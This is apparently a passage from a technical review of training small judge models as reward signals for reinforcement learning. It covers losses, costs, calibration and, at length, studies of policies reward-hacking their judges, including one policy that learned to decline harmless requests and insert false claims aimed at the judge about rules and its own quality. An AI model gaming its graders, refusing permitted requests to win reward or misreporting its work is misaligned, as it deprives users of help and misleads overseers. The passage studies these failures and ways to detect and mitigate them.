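For yes/no labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy. If the label $y$ is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and the model gives "accept" a probability of $p$, the loss on one example is

$$L = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

An example labelled "accept" adds 0.11 to the total if $p$ is 0.9 and 2.3 if $p$ is 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most. A language model that replies with a single word can learn this way without changes to its design, because $p$ is the probability of that word.

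Coman and colleagues trained on pairs of answers with a ranking loss, known as the Bradley–Terry loss. The model gives each answer a score $s$, and for a better answer $y^{+}$ and a worse answer $y^{-}$ to the same prompt $x$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, y^{+}) - s(x, y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 can be good for one prompt and poor for another. GRPO can still use these scores because it compares answers to the same prompt, but a developer cannot set one threshold for accepting answers to every prompt.

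If the labels are ratings, the model can learn to predict them, with squared error as its loss. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train PrefBERT, a model with only 150 million parameters. PrefBERT compares a long answer with a reference answer and scores its quality, which it learned to do from answers rated from 1 to 5. People preferred answers from policies trained with PrefBERT to answers from policies trained with older measures of text overlap.

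Sun and colleagues first trained OS-Shepherd on 96,600 examples to imitate a strong judge's verdicts and written reasons. They then trained it with GRPO on another 3,100 examples, mostly failed runs that look successful. They chose runs that the model judged wrongly in its most likely reply but correctly in some of several sampled replies. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for a reply in the wrong format.

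The table compares each model before and after training with a large judge. The last row gives the mathematics score of a policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model as judge, so it measures the judge only indirectly.

| Small model | Measure | Before training | After training | Large judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS, 7B | Agreement with Claude 3.7's labels | 68.7% | 87.4% | 92.0% (Claude 3.7) |
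| VERITAS, 14B | Agreement with Claude 3.7's labels | 75.3% | 89.9% | 92.0% (Claude 3.7) |
| OS-Shepherd, 9B | Accuracy against human labels | 76.7% | 86.1% | 89.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OS-Shepherd, 35B | Accuracy against human labels | 82.2% | 85.6% | 89.7% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Su and colleagues' verifier, 7B | Policy's mathematics score | 58.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% (Qwen2.5-72B) |

Claude 3.7 scores 92% against its own labels because it did not always give the same verdict on the same input, so the 14-billion-parameter VERITAS model is almost as close to Claude's labels as Claude itself. One of the researchers checked 100 examples and agreed with the small model on 91 and with Claude 3.7 on 85. The difference could be chance, but it is not surprising for a student to do better than its teacher here. If Claude's mistakes are partly random, the random ones tend to cancel out over 24,000 examples,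 though the consistent ones do not.

Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B both as the teacher for their verifier and to grade the final policies, which may have favoured policies trained with rewards from either model. But Qwen2.5-72B's grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's, so any such bias probably explains little of the result.

### Setting the threshold and checking the result

If the reward is 0 or 1, the developer has to choose how high $p$ must be for the model to accept a rollout. A sensible choice is the threshold that maximises $t - f$ on held-out rollouts with trusted labels, where $t$ is again the share of right outputs accepted and $f$ the share of wrong outputs accepted. Overall accuracy can mislead when most rollouts fail, as they did in the hard computer-use runs described earlier.

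On those hard runs, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model accepted 98% of the successes and 86% of the failures, so $t - f$ was 0.12. Training raised it to 0.24, and the 35-billion-parameter version reached 0.29. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap closed-source judge, scored 0.30 by the same measure, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.39. OS-Shepherd caught more of the failures than Gemini 3 Flash (58% for the smaller version, against 44%), but it also rejected more of the successes. Developers should compare their own classifier with the best cheap judge as well as with the most expensive one.

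The alternative to a threshold is to use $p$ itself as the reward. This raised the score of Su and colleagues' policies on university exam questions from 27.3% to 31.2% with one training algorithm and by about two points with a second. There was no gain with a third.

The held-out rollouts should also include plenty of each kind of question because, as Yue and Vance found, a classifier that is right 90% of the time can still reject nearly every right answer to one kind of question.

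### Running it beside training

The classifier needs memory and computing time while the policy trains. A 14-billion-parameter model takes about 28 gigabytes at the usual precision of two bytes per weight, which fits on one large GPU. Its scoring speed depends mostly on how much text it generates. Coman and colleagues' models give a score in one pass without generating text, and Su and colleagues' verifier generates one word. OS-Shepherd first generates a reason, of up to 512 tokens in its second training stage, which takes longer but lets a person check the reason.

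Zhou and colleagues gave the classifier's reward a weight of only 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct final answer. They also left it out of the first pass through the training data, because policies that received it from the start learned to earn this reward but ended up less accurate. With this schedule, average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and three repeat runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%. The share of reasoning that used the retrieved text rose from 61% to 70%. The same classifier gave the reward and measured this share, so the gain in accuracy is the better evidence.

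### When the classifier pays for itself

Suppose a large judge charges $c_J$ per verdict and the small model costs $c_S$ per verdict to run. The developer buys $n$ labels from the large judge and spends $F$ on training the small one. The classifier becomes the cheaper option once the developer needs more than

$$N^{*} = \frac{n\,c_J + F}{c_J - c_S}$$

verdicts. If training and running the small model cost almost nothing, $N^{*}$ is close to $n$. The developer then saves money as soon as training needs more verdicts than the labelling did.

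The table shows this calculation for computer-use rollouts at the prices given earlier. The figures are based on 5,000 labels, 80 GPU-hours of training at \$3 each, and a small model that costs as much to run as the 9-billion-parameter OS-Shepherd, about 0.13 cents per verdict. The small run has 30,720 verdicts.

| Large judge | Cost of labels | Break-even | Small run, large judge throughout | Small run, classifier |
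|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | \$422 | 8,000 verdicts | \$2,600 | \$700 |
| GPT-5.5 | \$223 | 10,700 verdicts | \$1,370 | \$500 |
| GPT-5-mini | \$11 | 315,000 verdicts | \$65 | \$290 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | \$10 | 386,000 verdicts | \$61 | \$290 |

A classifier saves money within a single small run if it replaces an expensive judge, but it takes more than ten such runs to recover its cost if it replaces a cheap one. When GPT-5-mini grades short answers, the whole run costs a few dollars, so the possible saving is too small to matter. The developer might still train a classifier to shorten the wait or to keep the judge from changing.

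The number of labels needed is the least certain part of the calculation. Coman and colleagues' models beat all earlier models on their main test after 1,000 pairs and stopped improving at about 4,000. In VERITAS, increasing the training labels from 6,000 to 24,000 raised agreement from 87.5% to 89.9%, though the test sets differed slightly. Five thousand labels may therefore be enough for a narrow question about text. Computer-use runs are harder to judge, and Sun and colleagues used about 100,000 examples. With 100,000 labels from Opus and a training cost 20 times as large, the break-even point rises to about 160,000 verdicts.

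Sun and colleagues' cost comparison leaves out labelling and training. They estimate that the 51,200 verdicts in a run cost about \$4,000 with Opus, \$2,300 with GPT-5.5 and \$68 with their 9-billion-parameter model, which makes it 30 to 60 times cheaper. But if the 322,000 verdicts behind their labels had each cost as much as one from GPT-5.5, labelling alone would have come to about \$14,300. Replacing GPT-5.5 would then have paid off only after six or seven runs, even without counting the 32 GPUs used for training. Other developers can download the trained model and save money from the first verdict, provided their agents resemble the ones it was trained on.

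If the policy drifts away from the rollouts the classifier was trained on, the developer has to label new ones. Labeling two more sets of the same size would triple the upfront cost and move the break-even point for Opus to about 24,000 verdicts. Human checking can also cost more than everything else in the table, since people took 47 minutes per computer-use run. But a careful developer would check a closed-source judge against people too, so this cost hardly affects the choice between the two.

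### Permission to train on a judge's verdicts

Providers restrict what customers may do with their models' outputs. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models, except for models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer did not distribute or sell them. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 barred customers from using its services to train competing models without its approval. Providers revise these terms, so a developer needs to read the current version before collecting labels.

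An exception for classifiers may not cover this use, because the classifier's scores are then used to train the policy. If the policy is a general-purpose assistant, a provider could argue that its model's outputs helped to build a competitor. The provider could make the same argument if the developer used the closed-source judge's verdicts directly as rewards, with no classifier in between. Open-weight teachers avoid the terms of a paid service but have their own licences. Coman and colleagues used only models under the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, so that others could use their data freely.

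### Does a classifier escape prior knowledge?

No published study appears to have run the swapped-reference test on both a trained classifier and the large judge that labelled its training data. The arguments and indirect evidence are mixed.

One reason for optimism is that a developer can train a classifier on cases where the text and common knowledge conflict. Ordinary training data contains few of these. When nearly all the reference answers are true, a model can get almost every label right by accepting true answers and ignoring the reference. The four combinations in Lee and colleagues' test would remove this shortcut:

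| Reference | Answer | Correct label | Verdict from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Accept | Accept |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Reject | Reject |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Reject | Accept |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Accept | Reject |

A model that grades from memory gets half of these examples right, the same as guessing. Each answer and each reference appears once with each label, so the model can learn nothing from either alone and has to compare them. The labels cost nothing, because they follow from how the examples were made. The examples would need some rewording, or the model might learn to look for identical strings and reject "United Kingdom" when the reference is "UK".

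Coman and colleagues came closest to testing this idea. In some of their 4,000 pairs, the worse answer sounded reasonable but the documents didn't support it, possibly because the model that wrote it had answered from memory. Their models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, picked the better answer in 70.0% to 75.2% of pairs on ContextualJudgeBench, a test of judging against a source. The best earlier model of the same type, with 27 billion parameters and 80,000 training pairs, scored 59.7%.

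The gain was largest for questions that the documents did not answer. For these, the new models ranked the response stating that the documents had no answer higher in 66% to 83% of pairs, compared with 8% to 31% for four reward models trained on general preferences. General training seems to teach a model to rank any answer above none. When Coman and colleagues trained models without the documents or the labels for whether the documents supported each answer, overall scores fell to between 52% and 57%.

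The new models also scored higher than much larger judges that write out their verdicts, such as a 70-billion-parameter model (51.4%) and OpenAI's o1 (55.3%). But the scoring method favored the small models, because a written verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer whichever answer was shown first. Guessing would therefore have scored 25%, compared with 50% for models that score each answer separately.

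On a second benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, the order reversed, with the new models scoring 59% to 63% and the general ones 67% to 74%. The new models improved when the researchers removed the documents. Coman and colleagues argue that the documents in this benchmark often have little to do with which answer is better. If so, the result also suggests that a model trained to rely on a source can do worse when the source is unhelpful. The researchers did not check their labels against human judgments or use the models to give rewards in reinforcement learning.

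A small model also has less stored knowledge to interfere with its grading, which may be why some of the smaller judges in Lee and colleagues' test had smaller gaps. But even Qwen3-4B often relied on stored knowledge when grading, and most of the classifiers described here are larger. PrefBERT is far smaller and must have much less stored knowledge, so it may also lack what it needs to recognise two names for the same thing.

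The main reason for doubt is that the teacher's prior knowledge affects its labels. If GPT-4o labels the examples, it will reject some answers for contradicting its prior knowledge, even though they match the reference. A student with the same knowledge can learn to do the same, but one without it may instead learn to reject answers for some other feature they share, such as recent dates or unfamiliar names. It would then reject correct answers that have this feature, and systematic errors of this sort spread to the policy. Setting the labels when the examples are constructed, or having people label them with the reference in front of them, would avoid this.

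The classifier can also rely on other surface cues instead of belief. If one model wrote most of the good answers in the training data, it can learn that model's style instead of the task. Coman and colleagues balanced their pairs so that each model wrote the better answer about as often as the worse one.

Before training a policy, the developer can run the swap test on the teacher, on the small model before its own training and on the finished classifier. The results would show whether training removed the dependence on prior knowledge, copied it from the teacher or left it unchanged. The test questions need to be different from those used for training. With 200 questions, only the teacher's 800 verdicts would cost much.

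### Scores that work as probabilities

A classifier that gives a rollout a score of 0.8 is calibrated if about 80% of the rollouts with that score are right. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a policy on such scores. Their judge, which their company FuturixAI built, has 26 billion parameters, so it is not small, but the same correction works for a model of any size. An added output layer gives the probability that a solution is correct, in one pass and without a reference answer. They ask with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, average the two probabilities to get $p$, and then apply

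$$r = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Agnihotri and Kapoor choose $a$ and $b$ to fit a set of labelled answers. For example, if the judge is overconfident and the best fit is $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, a probability of 0.9 becomes a reward of 0.77 and 0.5 becomes 0.27. They used 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, although about 100 were enough in their tests.

As long as $a$ is positive, the correction never changes which of two answers scores higher, so it can't fix the ranking when the judge's prior knowledge leads it to score a false answer above a true one. It does change the differences between scores, which matter here because this version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

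They trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100 steps. Its accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained with the answer key and 72.8% for one trained with random rewards. A judge built on the same underlying model, but using the probabilities of its answer words instead of the added layer, raised accuracy to 75.5%. During training, the new judge's scores differed from the true share of right answers by an average of 7 percentage points, and the other judge's by 14. But both judges had the same kind of correction, so the experiment doesn't show how much calibration contributed. Each policy had only one training run, so the 1.3-point difference between the policies trained with the two judges could be chance.

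Calibration on one set of problems does not always carry over to another. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the untrained policy mostly failed, the judge gave an average score of 0.28 although only 17% of the answers were right. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the answer key gave the reward, a difference that could again be due to chance. They suggest refitting the two numbers on about 100 hard problems but did not test this in training.

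The judge was also overconfident about computer programs and graduate-level science questions. Before the correction, only about three-quarters of the answers it scored above 0.9 were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge's limited information, since a model that reads a program without running it may miss a rare input that makes it fail. Refitting on 100 labelled programs brought the scores closer to the truth on average, but it could not help the judge identify which programs were wrong.

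## How small judges hold up when a model is trained against them

A small judge that agrees with its teacher on 90% of a test set can still fail in training. The test set is fixed, while the policy changes with every update and after a few hundred steps may write answers unlike any the judge was trained on. Training also reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, including bad answers it scores highly by mistake. One kind of bad answer may appear only once in ten thousand test examples, too rarely to affect measured accuracy much, and still make up most of the rollouts by the end of a run.

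### Why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a judge of 1.5 billion parameters made it more accurate, but the policy trained with it did worse than one trained with the original judge. The judge rechecked mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, with the reference answer in view. Fine-tuning on labelled verdicts raised the share of right answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%. The policy's best average score on six mathematics tests was 55.6 with the fine-tuned judge, compared with 57.3 with the original judge and 55.0 with the rule-based checker alone. The policy had started producing outputs that contained no real answer but that the fine-tuned judge accepted.

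Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge then rewards it. Suppose the policy writes $N$ rollouts per step, produces a certain kind of empty output with probability $\hat p$, and the judge accepts that output with probability $f$. The expected number of rewarded tricks per step, which they call exposure, is

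$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,f$$

In one study, a small policy was trained on mathematics problems against seven open-weight judges that compared its answers with a reference. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of output it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues retested the two judges from Huang's experiment, and the fine-tuned judge was again more accurate than the original, at 97.9% against 93.3%. On hard problems, however, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

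These runs exaggerate how quickly a policy finds such tricks. The original model produced empty outputs in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it 14 kinds of empty output. Without this training, the policy did not exploit the judge in three runs of 300 steps. Even with it, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, where a trick the judge accepts is often the only rewarded rollout in its group and therefore gets a large advantage.

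### Judges that reason before they score

The most detailed study of small judges in training is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale. They tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit, using general requests, such as essays and advice, that have no answer key. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b served as the standard. Its 0-to-9 ratings of answers provided about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

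The non-reasoning judges learned to output the rating directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the standard judge's written reasoning and ratings, then trained with GRPO to bring their ratings closer to the standard judge's. Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, for up to 1,200 steps. The standard judge scored the policies on 1,000 separate requests.

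The table gives each judge's agreement with the standard judge before any policy was trained against it (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and what the standard judge's scores showed after that training.

| Judge | How it reasons | Agreement | Policies trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Not at all | 87.8 | Hacked the judge |
| Qwen3-14B with rubrics | Not at all | 89.7 | Hacked the judge |
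| Qwen3-4B | At length, by imitation | 85.9 | Scored highly |
| Qwen3-8B | At length, by imitation | 89.3 | Scored highly |
| Qwen3-8B | About 200 tokens, by imitation | 86.0 | Improved, but less |
| Qwen3-8B | About 40 tokens, by imitation | 79.9 | Hacked the judge more severely |
| Qwen3-4B | Learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | Hacked the judge |
| Qwen3-8B | Learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Hacked the judge |

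Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned close to the maximum score of 9 from them, while the scores the standard judge gave those policies rose at first and then fell. Using a larger judge in training delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent it either, at any of four strengths. Rubrics written by the standard judge made the 14-billion-parameter judge more accurate, but policies still hacked it.

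Agreement on the test set would have been a poor basis for choosing among these judges. The 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated the standard judge's reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained by GRPO alone agreed with the standard judge equally well, at about 86, but training policies against them had opposite results. Size also mattered, since policies hacked even the reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters, though less severely.

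Reasoning also offsets much of the saving from using a small judge. The best judges generated nearly 1,000 tokens per verdict, and Liu and colleagues ran them on 32 GPUs, as many as they used to train the policy.

### What the high scores were worth

The policies trained with the long-reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found the same pattern in every one. The policy declined harmless requests and added text meant for the judge, with false claims about the rules and the quality of its own response.

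The standard judge gave these outputs high scores, despite instructions to mark down any output crafted to win one. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still missed it.

The small reasoning judges had probably learned the standard judge's reasoning so well that they shared its weaknesses, so a trick that worked on them also worked on the standard judge. The non-reasoning judges had different weaknesses, and the standard judge could detect tricks that exploited those. On this reading, every policy in the study hacked its judge if it trained for long enough, and the reasoning judges only made the hacking harder to detect.

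The trick also worked on a closed-source judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers about 90% of the time, putting it just above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers did as well on creative writing, and it scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, against 86.8% for o3. The policies built on the two Qwen models scored lower.

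A strong closed-source judge is therefore not a safe final check on a policy trained against a smaller judge. GPT-4.1 missed a problem that a person would have seen by reading a single output. It differed from the training judge in maker, size, instructions and method of comparison, so switching to a different model does not guarantee that the check will work. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer judges may notice what it missed, but Liu and colleagues did not test any.

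The finding also matters for other research that relies on one strong grader. Zhang and colleagues, who compared ratings with true-or-false verdicts, used the same gpt-oss-120b to score their trained policies. Nothing suggests that those policies had learned to fool the grader, but its scores alone could not rule that out.

### How deeply policies fool their judges

Liu and colleagues had no answer key, so they could not count how many bad answers each judge accepted. Wang (2026) could count them in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* because the task was school mathematics, which has known answers. Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight open-weight judges in twelve combinations, and ran each combination two to four times. The judges had up to 8 billion parameters and no special training. They saw no reference answer and replied with a single word.

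Wang measured how far a policy had fooled its judge with

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

where $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and $f$ the share it accepts now. $h$ is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table shows the smaller policy. A judge's AUC is the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, measured on the policy's answers before training, so guessing gives 0.5.

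| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | $h$, steps 101–150 | Step at which $h$ reached 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 19 |
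| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 14 |

Policies fooled the more accurate judges less. Over all twelve combinations, the rank correlation between $h$ and AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family of models, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Across families, size predicted this poorly, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended between 0.37 and 0.85.

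The timing is harder to explain, because neither the capability gap between judge and policy nor the judge's AUC clearly predicted when a policy would fool its judge in Wang's data. One theory is that this happens sooner when the judge is only slightly more capable than the policy, or less capable. The data gave this little support, with a correlation of 0.15 between timing and the gap (interval −0.52 to 0.72). For example, $h$ reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and 3-billion-parameter judge than with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 7-billion-parameter judge, although the first pair had the wider gap. The correlation between timing and the judge's AUC was 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92). All these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they treat the twelve combinations as independent although many share a judge or a policy.

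None of the twelve combinations raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, and with OLMo-2-1B as the judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With the answer key as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), but the smaller policy still showed no clear gain, so the judges do not fully explain its lack of progress.

Accuracy was more informative in Wang's study than in Lyu and colleagues', where it was misleading, because the policies exploited their judges in different ways. Wang's policies were mostly rewarded for ordinary wrong solutions. One policy solved a problem correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A test set contains many such mistakes, so AUC measures how well a judge catches them. Outputs with no answer are so rare before training that a test set barely measures whether a judge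 catches them.

The judge was smaller than the policy in only one of Wang's combinations. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies a clearly weaker judge, using closed models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights, judged a policy built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers counted it as hacking when the judge's verdicts became less accurate during training. According to Wang, they found that making the judge even weaker sped up the hacking. Their remedy is to have two copies of the policy argue in front of the judge, which picks a winner.

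### How trained judges age

A judge can also become less reliable because the answers get better, even if no policy exploits it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this with difficult mathematics problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters on answers from older models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and tested them on answers from newer models, which solved 42–50%. The judge had to pick the right answer from a pair by the same model, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

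Across three judges and three training methods, judges trained on older models' answers were always less accurate on newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. A policy that improves during a run could cause a similar loss of accuracy, although these judges were tested on answers from different models, not from a single model as it trained.

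Judges often lose more accuracy on unfamiliar questions than on newer answers. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they did 2 to 10 points worse on questions that were not in their training data. A developer usually knows which prompts the policy will train on, and can label answers to those prompts when building the judge. The judge's accuracy on those prompts will then overstate its accuracy on others.

### Judges that held up

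Yang and colleagues trained policies that learned to recall facts more reliably, then checked whether the policies had hacked the judge, Qwen2.5-72B. They hosted the judge themselves because their experiments needed tens of millions of verdicts, and a paid API would have cost too much. People graded 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. If the policies had hacked the judge, its agreement with the human graders should have fallen, but it rose from 89% to 95%.

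The six-point rise could be chance in samples of this size, but the type of error is more informative. People marked 80 of the 200 answers as wrong, and the judge accepted none of them. Its only mistakes were rejecting right answers, and it made fewer of these after training. With 80 wrong answers, the true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as about 4%. Five other judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, also accepted none of the 80.

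The task was easy for the judge because it was given the reference answer, the policy's answers were as short as possible, and the judge was about ten times as large as the main policies. Yang and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence for large self-hosted judges that compare short answers with a reference. It is weaker evidence for small judges, and little evidence about judges that grade without a reference.

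xVerify, a much smaller open-weight judge with half a billion parameters, has also held up. It compares a final answer with a reference and gives its verdict without reasoning. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, it accepted each kind of empty output on at most 0.4% of problems, and none of their policies exploited it. Huang and colleagues likewise found no hacking when they trained a policy with a judge that gives direct verdicts. In their tests, judges that wrote out their reasoning were easier to fool.

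This seems to contradict what Liu and colleagues found, but the tasks differ, since rating an essay takes much more reasoning than matching a short answer to a reference. Neither direct nor reasoning judges are more robust in general, so a developer should choose between them based on the task.

### Relabelling fresh rollouts

The obvious response to a changing policy is to keep retraining the judge on the policy's new answers. Singh and colleagues tested a version of this. They took judges trained on older models' answers and trained them further on newer models' answers. The judges had lost between 1.6 and 5.5 points on the newer answers, and the further training reduced this to between 0.4 and 2.9. Two of the three then did about as well on newer answers as judges trained only on newer answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind. On older answers, the updated judges lost at most 1.7 points.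 Updating a judge is thus nearly as good as training a new one, and a developer needs to pay only for the new labels.

The results show that relabelling helps a judge keep up with better answers, but not whether it stops a policy from exploiting the judge, because no policy was trained against these judges. To prevent such exploitation, WebRL, a method for training web-browsing agents, fits its reward model to the current policy's own rollouts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) says this reduces the mismatch that policies exploit, but still lists robustness under long training as an open problem.

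Fixing one weakness at a time may not be enough. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one kind of empty output, and each time the policy exploited another. They had correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs.

The relabelling also has to continue for as long as the training does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects faulty reward formulas for simulated tasks such as traffic control. The corrected rewards worked for policies trained from scratch, but in a blood glucose monitoring task, performance got worse when a new policy trained for much longer than the correction process had covered.

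Relabelling works only if the labeller can recognise how the policy is exploiting the judge. If gpt-oss-120b had labelled fresh rollouts from Liu and colleagues' Llama policy, it would have marked the refusals as excellent, and the small judge would have learned to reward them more strongly. At least some of the new labels should come from people or from tasks with known answers.

### Penalising steep gradients

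Instead of changing the judge, a developer can change how the policy learns from it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that tricks are often fragile. An odd piece of formatting may raise a judge's score sharply, while a slight change to it removes the effect. Real improvements in an answer should survive small changes. They therefore steer training away from places where the reward changes steeply, by maximising

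$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the policy's weights, $J(\phi)$ is the average reward from the judge, and the second term is a penalty that grows with how steeply that reward changes as the weights change. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The program estimates the penalty's effect by comparing the gradient at the current weights with the gradient after a tiny step.

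Two policies were trained on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the true answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Reward | Penalty | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge | None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge | Drift from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge | Steep gradients | 41.0% | 67.8% |
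| Rule-based checker | None | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Rule-based checker | Steep gradients | 56.2% | 75.7% |

A reference answer alone does not protect a judge this small. Even though the judge had the reference answers, the larger policy trained without a gradient penalty learned to hack the judge and almost stopped solving problems. Adding the penalty recovered most of the lost performance, but the rule-based checker still gave better results.

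The penalty adds little time to training. In one set-up, it lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. It acts only on the policy's weights and needs only the judge's scores, so it should work with a closed-source judge. In runs without the penalty, the gradient grew when the hacking began, which gives developers a warning sign without extra work.

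Neither the penalty nor the warning sign would help against a trick that works reliably. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could even favour a wrong behaviour if the judge rewards it evenly. The refusals in Liu and colleagues' study may be such a case, since they worked across many requests, under several versions of the instructions, and with two strong judges. Nobody appears to have tested the penalty on those refusals.

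### Checks during training

A developer can check a small judge by having a stronger one regrade a sample of rollouts at intervals. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, and hacking showed up as a widening gap between the two judges' scores. Regrading 200 rollouts every 20 steps takes 1,200 verdicts over the small run of 120 steps, about 4% of the run's total. Even at Claude Opus 4.8's price for judging computer-use agents, those verdicts would cost about \$100.

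This check flagged every non-reasoning judge in Liu and colleagues' study but missed the tricks that policies learned from the reasoning judges. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), recommends watching for other signs, including shifts in the score distribution, disagreement between judges, and unusually high rewards that no independent test supports. The sudden rise in Liu and colleagues' scores after step 700 would have been a good reason to inspect the outputs.

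People do not have to read many. If a share $s$ of rollouts uses a trick, a random sample of $n$ includes at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-s)^n$$

Reading 60 outputs gives a 95% chance of seeing a trick that 5% of rollouts use, but this helps only if the reader recognises it. An invented rule is easy to spot, whereas a reader who checks for fluency would miss the error in the solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The sample should therefore include problems with known answers wherever the task allows.
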